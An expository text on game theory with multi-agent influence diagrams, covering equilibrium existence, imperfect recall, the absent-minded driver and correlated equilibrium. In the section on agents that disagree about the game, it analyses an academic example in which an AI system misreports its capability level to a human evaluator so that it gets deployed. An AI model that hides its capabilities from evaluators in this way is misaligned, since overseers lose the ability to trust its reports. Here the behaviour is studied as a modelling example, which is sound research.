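Convexity is the condition that most easily fails. Suppose $B$ maps each number from 0 to 1 to a set of such numbers, where $B(x)$ is $\{1\}$ when $x$ is below 1/2, $\{0\}$ when $x$ is above 1/2, and $\{0,1\}$ when $x$ is exactly 1/2. Then $B$ has no fixed point, because the response jumps from 1 to 0 without passing through the values between. If $B(1/2)$ were the whole interval from 0 to 1, then 1/2 would be a fixed point. The firm's best responses in the hiring game have no such gap, because when all hard workers and two thirds of lazy ones go to university, hiring graduates with any probability from 0 to 1 is optimal.

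The existence proof uses mixed policies because an agent's set of best responses in decision rules need not be convex, even with perfect recall. Suppose an agent gets 1 for stopping, 1 for going and then choosing left, and 0 for going and then choosing right. It can get the maximum of 1 by going and then choosing left, or by stopping, even if its rule is to choose right whenever it goes. Averaging these two policies rule by rule gives a policy that goes with probability 1/2 and, after going, chooses left with probability 1/2. Its expected payoff is ½ + ½ · ½ = 0.75, so the average of two best responses is not a best response here, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply directly to decision rules.

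Finite domains matter too. With infinitely many actions, an agent may have no best response at all.

### From mixed policies back to decision rules

The last step uses a theorem by Harold Kuhn, which Hammond and colleagues adapt to MAIDs in the 2023 paper. If an agent has perfect recall, then for each of its mixed policies, some policy made up of decision rules produces the same probabilities for everything in the game, whatever the other agents do.

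Under perfect recall, each context records all the agent's earlier choices and what it saw when making them. Say that a deterministic policy fits a context if it would have made every choice recorded there. If $\mu^i$ is the mixed policy, the corresponding decision rule is

$$\pi_D(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)=\frac{\mu^i(\text{policies that fit }\mathrm{pa}_D\text{ and choose }d\text{ in it})}{\mu^i(\text{policies that fit }\mathrm{pa}_D)}.$$

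This is the probability of choosing $d$ given what the agent's own past choices reveal about its draw. If the denominator is 0, the agent never reaches the context and the row can be anything. When the agent's probabilities along any course of events are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator. The product is the probability of drawing a policy that makes all of those moves, which is the same as under the mixed policy.

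The original stop-or-go problem shows why Kuhn's rules work better than averaging. Stopping gives 0, and after going the agent receives +1 or −1 as it chooses. If the agent draws "stop, then −1" or "go, then +1" with equal probability, its expected payoff is 1/2. Under Kuhn's rules, it goes with probability 1/2. Once it has gone, it can only have drawn "go, then +1", so it chooses +1 with certainty. The expected payoff is still 1/2, whereas averaging the two policies rule by rule gave 0. The agent must remember whether it went for its second choice to depend on the first.

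The existence proof starts from an equilibrium in mixed policies and replaces every agent's mixed policy with Kuhn's decision rules. This changes neither the agents' expected payoffs nor what any agent would get by switching to a deterministic policy. Since no agent could gain from such a switch before the replacement, none can afterwards. For any randomised policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well, so no agent can gain by switching to other randomised rules either. The decision rules therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

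Perfect recall guarantees an equilibrium in decision rules, but so does a weaker condition on the diagram, sufficient recall. If agents forget so much that even sufficient recall fails, there may be no such equilibrium.

### Equilibrium one decision at a time

Every finite MAID without absent-mindedness has a single-decision equilibrium, however much the agents forget. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only one of its decision rules. The proof assigns each decision to a separate agent with the original owner's payoffs. Each new agent moves only once and therefore has perfect recall, so by the theorem above the divided game has a Nash equilibrium. The same decision rules form a single-decision equilibrium in the original game.

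One can also apply Kakutani's theorem to the decision rules directly. With all other rules fixed, expected utility is linear in the remaining one, so the set of optimal rules for each decision is convex. This argument fails for absent-minded agents, who may use the same rule twice in one play. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers games including those with such agents, and shows that it is computationally hard to decide whether a game has a profile in which behaviour at each information set is optimal given everything else. The paper also covers a weaker requirement, that no slight change at a single information set would help to a first approximation. Finding a profile that approximately meets it belongs to a class of problems that always have a solution.

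A single-decision equilibrium is easier to guarantee than a Nash equilibrium because its requirement is weaker. The stop-or-go problem and the two-managers example both have single-decision equilibria that could be improved by changing two rules at once. In the hiring game, the two concepts coincide because each agent has only one decision. A game with forgetful agents can have a single-decision equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium.

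### Perfect information and deterministic equilibria

A MAID has perfect information if all agents' decisions can be ordered so that each decision's parents include every earlier decision and its parents. It may still contain chance events that no agent observes. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) note in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that such a game always has a deterministic Nash equilibrium.

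One can find the equilibrium by working backwards from the last decision, where the context contains everything that any agent has seen or done. The probabilities of hidden events given that context therefore do not depend on anyone's decision rules, so each context has an action that is best whatever those rules are. Once the last rule is fixed, the same reasoning applies to the decision before it, and so on back to the first. Each agent then has rules that are optimal in every context. Because perfect information includes perfect recall, an agent's rules together are a best response to the other agents' rules.

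In an example from Hammond and colleagues' 2021 paper, two taxis park one after the other outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but taxis that park at the same hotel compete for guests. If we work backwards, the second taxi goes to whichever hotel the first did not choose, so the first takes the expensive one. The game has two other deterministic equilibria. In one, the second taxi's policy is always to park at the expensive hotel, so the first goes to the cheap one. This policy is a best response only because the first taxi never takes the expensive hotel. If it did, the second would get 2 by parking there too and 3 by going to the cheap hotel.

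If we add an arrow $T\to D_F$ to the hiring game, the firm sees the worker's temperament as well as the degree, and the game has perfect information. Solving it backwards, we find that the firm hires hard workers and rejects lazy ones whether or not they have degrees, so nobody studies. The worker's expected payoff rises to 2.5, compared with 2 when hard workers have to get a degree to show their temperament.

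A game can have a deterministic equilibrium without perfect information. The hiring game has deterministic equilibria when the firm sees only the degree, and even when it sees nothing.

### When agents disagree about the game

The expected payoffs in the definition of Nash equilibrium all come from one diagram, which every agent is usually assumed to know. Hammond and colleagues (2023) state that all agents know the game's probabilities and payoffs. Agents can still have private information. For example, the firm does not know the worker's temperament, but both sides know this, and both put the chance that a worker is hard-working at 1/2.

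*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, by Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, drops the assumption. In the paper's example, a human evaluates an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system reports its capability level, truthfully or not, and the human decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human can see the true level and is testing for honesty. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

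The system wrongly believes that the human cannot see its capabilities and is testing for dangerous ones, with a payoff of 1 for deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities. It also believes that the human sees the situation the same way.

In one equilibrium of the true diagram, the system reports truthfully and the human deploys it exactly when it reports truthfully. In one equilibrium of the diagram the system believes in, the system always reports low capabilities and the human deploys exactly those systems that report low. A low report then carries no information, and deploying is worth 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 5 = 0.4 to the human. If each side follows the equilibrium of the diagram it believes in, a highly capable system hides its capabilities and the human refuses to deploy it, which is not an equilibrium of either diagram.

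Foxabbott and colleagues represent such situations with a set of subjective MAIDs, one of which describes the real situation. Each consists of an ordinary MAID and every agent's probabilities over the subjective MAIDs in the set. The example needs only two, S₁ and S₂, where S₁ describes the real situation. In S₁, the human is certain of S₁ and the system is certain of S₂. In S₂, both are certain of S₂. Together, these probabilities determine what each agent believes about the other's beliefs, at every level.

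Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence diagrams also represent what agents believe about the game and about each other. They connect the agents' mental models in a graph but assume a common prior, so all the agents' beliefs come from one probability distribution, updated on what each has learned. Agents with differing beliefs can then be modeled in an ordinary game, where a chance event first selects the true situation and each agent sees only part of it, so the existence theorem for ordinary games applies.

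Suppose both sides agreed that the human tests for honesty with probability $\lambda$ and for capabilities otherwise, and that only the human knew which. If the human used the deployment rules above, a highly capable system would get $2\lambda-1$ by telling the truth and $1-2\lambda$ by hiding its capabilities, so it would hide them when $\lambda$ was below 1/2. A common prior can therefore leave the system unsure which test it faces or, if honesty tests are rare, nearly certain that an honesty test is a capabilities test. But it can't reproduce the original example, because the system there assigns probability 0 to the real situation. A common prior would have to do the same, yet the human is certain of that situation.

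Foxabbott and colleagues define a Nash equilibrium for these diagrams as a set of policies in which each agent maximises its expected utility according to its own beliefs. They state that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many subjective MAIDs, every domain is finite and every MAID has perfect recall. Their proof applies Kakutani's theorem directly to behaviour at each information set, without checking that the sets of best responses are convex, as the theorem requires. A proof using mixed policies would avoid this problem if agents also had perfect recall across games they cannot tell apart, but the paper assumes it only within each game.

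They also argue that Nash equilibrium is unnatural in this setting. A policy has to cover contexts from every diagram in the set, including diagrams that the agent considers impossible. The human is certain that the test is for honesty, so they expect to lose nothing by choosing at random in the capabilities test. If they do, always reporting low is also a best response for the system, because its report doesn't affect its chance of deployment. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. But the system believes that the human is running a capabilities test, in which deploying a system that always reports low is worth 0.4, so it has no reason to expect a human it thinks is rational to choose at random. The equilibrium fits each agent's beliefs about the game, but not its belief that the other agent is rational.

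The paper's alternative is to give the agents beliefs of finite depth. At the lowest level, an agent treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed and solves an ordinary decision problem. Its solution becomes fixed behaviour at the next level up, where another agent responds to it, and so on until every agent in the real situation has a policy. The paper calls the result a recursive best response solution. The procedure requires that, for each context an agent might encounter, the agent considers possible at least one game in which that context could arise.

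The example assumes the system believes that the human expects truthful reports. A human who expected this and was testing for capabilities would deploy only systems that report a low level, so the system always reports low. The real human anticipates this, sees the true level and deploys the system only if its report is true.

This prediction depends on the behaviour assumed at the lowest level. If the system instead thought that the human expected random reports, it would expect the human to ignore them and always deploy, since deploying is worth 0.4 on average. It would then have no reason to hide its capabilities.

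## How forgetting can leave a game without an equilibrium

When agents have perfect recall, the proof that an equilibrium exists converts their mixed policies into decision rules with the same effect. This conversion is not always possible when agents forget, so some games have no Nash equilibrium in decision rules, even with only two players and two actions at every decision.

### One rule or two

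Fox and colleagues distinguish forgetfulness from absent-mindedness. A forgetful agent has forgotten an earlier observation or choice but knows which decision it is facing. An absent-minded agent does not know whether it has already chosen. A forgetful agent can therefore use a different rule for each decision, whereas an absent-minded agent has to use the same rule twice, with a fresh random draw each time.

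Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 1 for choosing left once and right once, in either order. A forgetful agent can plan to choose left at the first decision and right at the second, which guarantees a payoff of 1. An absent-minded agent must choose left with the same probability $p$ each time, so it succeeds with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2.

A forgetful agent and an absent-minded agent have the same ordinary MAID graph, with two decisions and no arrow from the first to the second. Fox and colleagues show the difference in a mechanised graph, which adds a node for each decision rule and an arrow from it to every decision that uses it. The forgetful agent has two rule nodes with one arrow each, and the absent-minded agent has one rule node with two arrows. Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same possible actions and the same possible contexts. Under perfect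 recall, the later decision has the earlier one as an extra parent, so their contexts differ and they cannot share a rule.

### Matching pennies with a forgetful player

In an example from Fox and colleagues, Alice and Bob play matching pennies, but Bob has to choose twice. He submits heads or tails in advance and has to confirm his choice on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. Bob wins 1 from Alice if his two choices match each other and differ from hers. Otherwise, he loses 1 to her. The table gives Bob's payoffs.

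| Bob's two choices | Alice plays heads | Alice plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | −1 | 1 |
| heads, tails | −1 | −1 |
| tails, heads | −1 | −1 |
| tails, tails | 1 | −1 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because the loser could always have won by choosing differently. To see whether randomising helps, let $a$ be the probability that Alice plays heads, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that Bob chooses heads the first and second time. Then

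$$EU_B=2\big[(1-a)\,pq+a\,(1-p)(1-q)\big]-1.$$

Whatever Alice's rule is, Bob can pick the side she plays less often and choose it both times. He then wins at least half the time, so a best response gives him a payoff of at least 0. His payoff in any equilibrium would therefore be at least 0.

Alice can similarly respond to Bob's rules by playing heads if he is more likely to choose heads twice than tails twice, and tails otherwise. Bob's probability of winning is then the smaller of $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$. The product of these two is $p(1-p)\cdot q(1-q)$, which is at most $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. Bob's payoff is therefore at most $2\cdot\tfrac14-1=-\tfrac12$, a bound he reaches by tossing a fair coin both times. In an equilibrium, his payoff would have to be at least 0 and at most −1/2, so none exists.

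If both players had perfect recall, the two bounds would be equal, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With an arrow from Bob's first choice to his second, he could make the first by tossing a fair coin and repeat the result in the second. He would never forfeit, and his expected payoff would be 0 whatever Alice did. If Alice also tossed a fair coin, neither could gain by changing policy. Without that arrow, Bob can't randomize his first choice and still be sure that his second will match it.

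### Why the existence proof fails

Suppose Alice plays heads with probability 1/2. Bob then has exactly two best responses, always heads and always tails, and each gives him 0. Averaging them rule by rule gives a policy under which Bob tosses a fair coin at each decision. His choices then differ half the time, and his expected payoff falls to −1/2. This average is not a best response, so the set of best responses lacks the convexity that Kakutani's theorem requires.

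This failure of convexity, to which Fox and colleagues attribute the missing equilibrium, only blocks one proof that an equilibrium exists. Convexity can also fail under perfect recall, where Kuhn's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium. Bob lacks perfect recall, and he has no decision rules that match a mixed policy of drawing "always heads" or "always tails" with equal probability. To match it, his second choice would have to depend on his first, which he can't see.

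Bob's best response also jumps as Alice's rule changes. He always chooses heads if she plays heads less than half the time, and always tails if she plays it more than half the time. At exactly one half, he is indifferent between these two policies, but any policy that randomises between heads and tails is worse. Alice's best response to either of his two policies is to match it, and Bob then does better by switching to the other.

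The game still has a single-decision equilibrium, in which all three decisions are fair coin tosses. If Bob changes only one of his rules, he still wins with probability 1/4, so his payoff stays at −1/2. Alice can't gain by changing her rule either, because Bob is equally likely to choose heads twice or tails twice. But if Bob changed both rules to "always heads", his payoff would rise to 0.

### The absent-minded driver

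The standard example of absent-mindedness comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver in a bar plans the trip home. Taking the first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), taking the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The driver cannot tell the two exits apart or remember having passed one.

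If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, the expected payoff is

$$(1-p)\cdot 0+p(1-p)\cdot 4+p^2\cdot 1=4p-3p^2.$$

The expected payoff has slope $4-6p$, so it is greatest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. The deterministic rules do worse, since always continuing gives 1 and always exiting gives 0. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives 1.25. Choosing randomly between the deterministic rules before setting out would not help, because neither ever takes the driver home.

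Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any absent-minded decision problem, randomising helps for some choice of payoffs. They take a sequence of events in which the agent chooses two different actions in the same context, and set the payoff to 1 if exactly that sequence occurs and 0 otherwise. No deterministic rule can produce the sequence, but any rule that gives every action positive probability sometimes will.

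### What the driver should optimise

The driver has no opponent, so continuing with probability 2/3 is an equilibrium of this one-agent game. The difficulty is whether the driver should still want to follow that rule on reaching an intersection. Every trip includes the first intersection and two thirds include the second. Over many trips, then, 3/5 of the intersections that the driver meets are first ones. Suppose the driver uses this as the probability of being at the first intersection and can choose a new $p$ for the present intersection and any later one. The expected payoff is now

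$$\tfrac35(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25\big(4(1-p)+p\big).$$

This gives 1.6 if the driver keeps to $p=2/3$, but 1.8 if the driver switches to $p=1/3$. But a driver who reasons like this at every intersection reaches the second one less often, so the 3/5 is no longer correct. The only rule that this reasoning gives the driver no reason to change is to continue with probability 4/9. The expected payoff of that rule, calculated at the bar, is only 32/27, or about 1.19.

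Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical because the driver has learned nothing since leaving the bar. The driver already knew that an intersection would come up, and still has the same preferences. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to the plan made at the bar is the right rule of behaviour, but they see a conflict between following a good plan and maximising expected payoff at the intersection.

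Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations differ at the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one intersection controls only what happens there. The same reasoning will apply at the other intersection, but the driver can coordinate the two choices only at the planning stage. The driver should therefore take the probability of continuing at the other intersection as fixed at 2/3. Exiting now is worth

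$$\tfrac35\cdot 0+\tfrac25\cdot 4=\tfrac85,$$

and continuing is worth

$$\tfrac35\left(\tfrac13\cdot 4+\tfrac23\cdot 1\right)+\tfrac25\cdot 1=\tfrac85.$$

The driver is indifferent between continuing and exiting, so there is no reason to abandon the plan. If the driver normally continues with probability $p$, the advantage of continuing over exiting at an intersection is $(4-6p)/(1+p)$. The numerator is the slope of the expected payoff calculated at the bar, so the advantage is zero at the same $p$ that the driver would choose there.

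Piccione and Rubinstein had done the same calculation and proved that an optimal rule always passes this test, but they question whether it is the only reasonable test. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when identical circumstances may come up again. A driver who expects to repeat whatever they decide now will arrive at 4/9 instead. They think the usual description of the game doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify whether the driver can revise the plan or how much of the future a revision covers.

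Treating the driver as two people can also add possibilities that the original problem lacks. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a proposal by Itzhak Gilboa to replace the driver with two agents, each equally likely to reach the first intersection. In one equilibrium, both agents continue with probability 2/3. In another, one always exits and the other always continues, which a single absent-minded driver cannot do because he must use the same rule at both intersections. The two agents then get home whenever the one who continues comes first, so their expected payoff is 2.

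The probability of 3/5 can also be questioned, because one could instead divide the probability of each trip equally among the intersections on it. With $p=2/3$, a third of trips end at the first intersection and the rest include both, so the probability of being at the first is $\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac23$. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the plan fails even the test that Aumann and colleagues favour.

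Piccione and Rubinstein show that the alternative can lead to bad bets, though they do not claim to know which beliefs are right. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a trip has one intersection or two, and the driver continues at every intersection. At an intersection, a driver who divides probabilities by trip thinks that a one-intersection trip has probability 1/2, and so will accept a bet that wins \$1.10 on a one-intersection trip and loses \$1 on a two-intersection trip. If the bet is offered at every intersection, the driver wins \$1.10 half the time and loses \$2 the other half.

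Reaching an intersection can also change how much the driver values the trip, from 4/3 at the bar to 8/5 on the road under the original beliefs. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) observe that absent-mindedness may change probabilities without new information, and that something similar happens with imperfect recall more generally.

An agent in a MAID chooses its decision rules before play, so the dispute doesn't affect the definition of a best response. The driver's best response is to continue with probability 2/3. The dispute does affect what counts as changing a single decision, because an absent-minded agent could change either its action on one occasion or the rule it uses on every occasion. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the one-occasion test to games with several players and shows that every finite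 game has equilibria based on this test, even if the game has no Nash equilibrium in decision rules.

### An absent-minded player with an opponent

Fox and colleagues also give an absent-minded version of matching pennies. Bob's penny starts heads up, and he can turn it over or leave it. If he leaves it, he later sees heads again, can't remember whether he has already decided, and decides again by the same rule. If he turns the penny over on this second occasion, he loses 2 to Alice. Otherwise he wins 1 if his penny differs from hers and loses 1 if they match.

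Let $k$ be the probability that Bob leaves the penny each time he decides. He ends up with tails and no penalty with probability $1-k$, with heads with probability $k^2$, and with the penalty with probability $k(1-k)$. If Alice plays heads with probability $a$, his expected payoff is

$$EU_B=(1-k)(2a-1)+k^2(1-2a)-2k(1-k).$$

The coefficient of $k^2$ is $3-2a$, which is always positive, so the graph of Bob's payoff against $k$ curves upwards and its highest point is at one end. His best response is therefore either always to leave the penny or always to turn it at once. Alice can match either policy, and Bob would then want to switch, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in decision rules. In the driver's problem, the curve $4p-3p^2$ bends downwards, so randomising helps.

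In one profile that passes the one-occasion test, Bob always turns his penny and Alice always plays tails. Bob loses 1. If he left the penny just this once, he would still follow his usual rule and turn it next time, and he would lose 2. But if he changed the rule itself to "always leave it", he would win 1.

Game trees can also lack an equilibrium. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gives a finite game that has no Nash equilibrium when players randomise separately at each information set. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell and Kuhn with the earlier result that such equilibria can fail to exist when mixed policies and decision rules are not equivalent. The forgetful matching-pennies game has no equilibrium as a tree either, because redrawing a diagram as a tree preserves its equilibria.

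### Where forgetting is a reasonable assumption

Someone with a good memory can still have imperfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a person might remember every intersection on a highway perfectly and still be unable to work out that the current one is the seventeenth. They also describe an interpretation by Isbell in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose members want the same thing but act at different times. The organisation has to keep their instructions simple or cannot pass information between them.

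Detwarasiti and Shachter use influence diagrams for teams like this, whose members may have to commit to decisions at the same time or may find it impractical to keep and share full records. In their example, adapted from Marschak and Radner, a shipyard has a new dock and a less efficient old one. A dock supervisor first decides whether to move equipment to the old dock in case the yard needs both. Two managers, who see that decision, each negotiate privately over a different ship and have to accept or reject an offer without knowing the other's price. One can treat the yard as a single agent that negotiates over one ship, then forgets the price and its answer before negotiating over the other.

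If everyone in a game has the same payoff and nobody is absent-minded, there is always a Nash equilibrium, however little information they share. The best deterministic policy profile for the whole group is one, since no member can improve on it. With an opponent, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, forgetful Bob could be thought of as two teammates who have to choose the same side without communicating, while Alice tries to match them.

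When communication is limited, the modeller still has to decide which arrows to include. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of an officer who can see a battlefield but cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery officer. The first officer may still be able to send an order to open fire. A diagram would then have an arrow from the order to the artillery officer's decision, but none from the enemy's position to that decision.

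Absent-mindedness is a natural model of policies without memory. In a Markov game, agents act step by step, and the game moves between states with probabilities that depend on the current state and everyone's actions. Fox and colleagues note that agents in these games often must learn a policy that depends only on the current state and is the same at every step. Such agents are absent-minded because one decision rule governs many decisions. Some Markov games with infinitely many steps have no Nash equilibrium in such policies. Fox and colleagues attribute this to absent-mindedness, since an equilibrium in decision rules exists if agents can use a different rule at each step.

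## Shared random signals: mixed policies and correlated equilibrium

Forgetful Bob often forfeits because he has to randomise his two choices separately. If both choices could depend on one coin toss made before the game, they would always match and Alice still couldn't predict them. This shared draw gives the game an equilibrium. When several agents share a draw, it can also lead to outcomes better than any Nash equilibrium.

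### One draw for one agent

Fox and colleagues represent the draw by adding a variable $C^i$ to the diagram. $C^i$ has no parents, because agent $i$ makes the draw before anything else happens, and it has an arrow into each of agent $i$'s decisions. Each value of $C^i$ stands for a complete policy. Agent $i$ chooses the probability of each value, so $C^i$ is a decision variable. The other agents do not observe it.

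If every value stands for a deterministic policy, the agent has a mixed policy, as in the existence proof for agents with perfect recall. If the policies may randomise, the agent has a behavioural mixture and randomises both before play and at each decision. For example, a driver might randomly pick one of two biased coins before leaving the bar and then toss that coin at every intersection.

In the forgetful game, suppose Bob draws "heads twice" or "tails twice" with probability 1/2 each, and Alice tosses a fair coin. Both policies Bob might draw are best responses to her coin toss, and Alice can't gain by changing her policy because Bob is equally likely to play heads or tails. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and Bob's expected payoff is 0. Without the draw, he could guarantee himself at most −1/2. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) solves a version in which Bob loses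 2 instead of 1 for a mismatch, and gets the same probabilities.

Every finite MAID has a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies, even if the agents are forgetful, because Nash's theorem applies to the game in which each agent chooses among its deterministic policies. A forgetful agent can reproduce any set of decision rules with a mixed policy, so it gains nothing by randomising separately at each decision instead.

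An absent-minded agent may do better by randomising at each decision than by drawing from deterministic policies, as the absent-minded driver does. An equilibrium in mixed policies may therefore no longer be an equilibrium if such an agent can also randomise at each decision. It remains one in the absent-minded version of matching pennies, where Bob can draw "always leave the penny" or "turn it at once" with equal probability. If Alice tosses a fair coin, this gives him 0, while leaving the penny with probability $k$ each time gives him $-2k(1-k)$, which is never more than 0. With behavioural mixtures, an equilibrium exists for absent-minded agents in general. Nash's theorem for finite tables does not prove this, because there are infinitely many policies to draw from, but Irving Glicksberg extended the theorem to cases like this one, where payoffs vary continuously with the policies.

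Mixed policies can be very long to write down. In the road-building example, an owner's decision rule takes 54 numbers to specify, whereas a mixed policy needs a probability for each of the trillions of deterministic rules.

A shared draw also makes an agent's choices informative about each other. Fox adds two players to his version of the forgetful game. One, the guesser, sees a report of the forgetful player's first choice and tries to guess the second. The other decides, without the guesser knowing, whether the report is true or reversed. If the forgetful player randomised each choice separately, the report would be useless to the guesser, whether true or reversed. With the shared draw, the two choices always match, so the guesser should believe a true report and invert a reversed one. Fox uses this to show that a stricter kind of equilibrium, which requires equilibrium play in every part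 of the game that the diagram marks as self-contained, may not exist even in mixed policies. It would require the guesser to have one rule that is optimal for both true and reversed reports, and no such rule exists.

### Whether a forgetful agent can use the draw

The draw changes the game by making $C^B$ a parent of both of Bob's decisions, which had no parents in the original diagram. He can now base his choices on something he previously couldn't see. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a behavioural mixture changes the game's specification. The original game, in which Bob can only use separate decision rules, still has no equilibrium.

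In Bob's case, the change in effect lets him remember his first choice. Suppose he writes "heads" on a slip of paper before he submits that choice, and reads the slip when he makes his second. If he followed it the first time, he now knows what he submitted. But if he can keep a slip of paper, he could also have written down the choice itself. A modeller who allows the draw should have a reason why its result is available at the second decision but the first choice is not.

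The draw can coordinate an agent's choices, but it gives the agent no information about what happens during play. In the earlier example, an agent sees a coin land, can continue, and then has to name the face, which it has forgotten. If it remembered the face, it could always get 2. A draw made before the coin lands is independent of the coin, so the agent can still average at most 1.5.

Teams are a more natural case, because two teammates can toss a coin before the game and then have no contact during it. Fox and colleagues accept an initial random draw for such teams, but they follow Kuhn in thinking that it is often more natural to model a single agent as randomising when it reaches each decision. A team can also do both, by agreeing on a plan that leaves some randomising to its members.

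Alice must not see the result of Bob's draw. If there were an arrow from $C^B$ to her decision, she could match whatever he had drawn, and he would lose every time. That game would have no equilibrium, because both players would know the result and be left with the original forgetful game, which has none.

### One draw for several agents

In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, all the agents' policies can depend on the same random draw. In the usual description, a mediator draws a deterministic policy for every agent from a known distribution $\kappa$ and tells each agent its own policy. The diagram represents the draw as a variable $C$ with no parents. $C$ is a chance variable because no player chooses its probabilities. The agents' choices are still decision variables because the agents are free to ignore the mediator.

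The distribution $\kappa$ is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying when the others obey. For every agent $i$, every deterministic policy $\pi^i$ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative $\hat\pi^i$, this requires

$$\sum_{\pi^{-i}}\kappa(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\,\Big[EU^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-EU^i(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\Big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

If we divide by the total probability of recommending $\pi^i$, the left side becomes the agent's expected loss from disobeying, given what it can infer from its recommendation about the other agents' recommendations. These inequalities are called obedience inequalities.

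The game of chicken shows what a mediator can add. Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each chooses to yield or go without seeing the other's choice. The first payoff in each cell belongs to the driver who picks the row.

| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs come from an example of Aumann's, retold in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024), with one action removed for each player. In the two deterministic Nash equilibria, one driver goes, the other yields, and their payoffs add up to 9. In the third equilibrium, each driver yields with probability 2/3. Yielding and going are then both worth 14/3 to each driver, so their expected payoffs add up to 28/3, or about 9.33.

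Now let a mediator choose among "both yield", "only the first driver goes" and "only the second driver goes" with probability 1/3 each. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will yield, so going is worth 7 and yielding is worth 6. A driver who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go. Yielding is then worth ½ · 6 + ½ · 2 = 4, and going is worth ½ · 7 + ½ · 0 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, for a total of 10.

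The mediator can do slightly better by more often recommending that both drivers yield. Let $x$ be the probability of that recommendation and $y$ the probability of each of the other two. A driver who hears "yield" will obey as long as $6x+2y\ge 7x$, so $x$ can be at most $2y$. Setting $x=2y$ gives $x=1/2$ and $y=1/4$, and each driver then expects 5.25. The total of 10.5 is the highest in any correlated equilibrium of this game. The total would be 12 if both drivers always yielded, but then either would gain by going.

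Every finite MAID has a correlated equilibrium, because the mediator can draw each agent's policy independently according to an equilibrium in mixed policies. An agent then learns nothing about the other agents' policies from its recommendation, so the obedience inequalities only require each recommended policy to be a best response. Forges and Ray also mention proofs by Hart and Schmeidler and by Nau and McCardle that don't use Nash's theorem. The inequalities are linear in $\kappa$, so any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. A weighted average of two Nash equilibria need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the agents' probabilities multiply.

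A mediator can't improve both players' payoffs in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, so forgetful Bob still gets 0. Forges and Ray list other games in which correlation adds nothing, including some standard models of competing firms.

Aumann's example uses private signals instead of recommendations. A device picks A, B or C at random. The first player learns only whether it picked A, and the second learns only whether it picked C. In chicken, the first driver goes on A and the second goes on C, which produces the same three outcomes with the same probabilities. Forges and Ray explain that direct recommendations can reproduce any equilibrium based on other signals, so one can study correlated equilibrium without specifying the signals. They also describe a later result of Aumann's that needs no mediator. If agents share a common prior about everything, including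 each other's actions, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected utility, their behaviour forms a correlated equilibrium.

Forges and Ray report that in laboratory experiments with a mediator, the vast majority of subjects follow the mediator's recommendations. It is hard to tell from this whether subjects have worked out that obeying is optimal or obey for some other reason.

### Private and public recommendations

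The drivers must not hear each other's recommendations. If both knew that the mediator had told both to yield, each would go, because 7 is better than 6. A draw that everyone sees in full can only select a Nash equilibrium. For example, a fair public coin toss could decide which driver goes, giving each an expected payoff of 4.5.

Fox and colleagues state the general result that public recommendations can achieve any average of Nash equilibrium payoffs, and private ones can go beyond those averages. In chicken, no average of Nash payoffs has a total above 28/3, but private recommendations can reach a total of 10.5. If the chosen equilibrium is mixed, as in matching pennies, the public signal should name only the equilibrium and leave the agents to randomise in private, because announcing the actions would let the loser switch.

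In the diagram, public recommendations are arrows from $C$ directly into every agent's decisions. For private recommendations, Fox and colleagues put a separate variable between $C$ and each agent, which passes on only that agent's part of the draw.

A mediator can also ask agents to commit to following its recommendations before hearing them. In an example of Moulin and Vial's that Forges and Ray discuss, the only correlated equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. A mediator instead offers to draw one of three outcomes with equal probability, with payoffs (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7). Each player expects 4 if both accept, and a player who refuses while the other accepts can expect at most 8/3. Both therefore accept, though they would not always follow the recommendation if they could hear it first. Game theorists call this a coarse correlated equilibrium. It requires some way to hold the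 players to their commitment.

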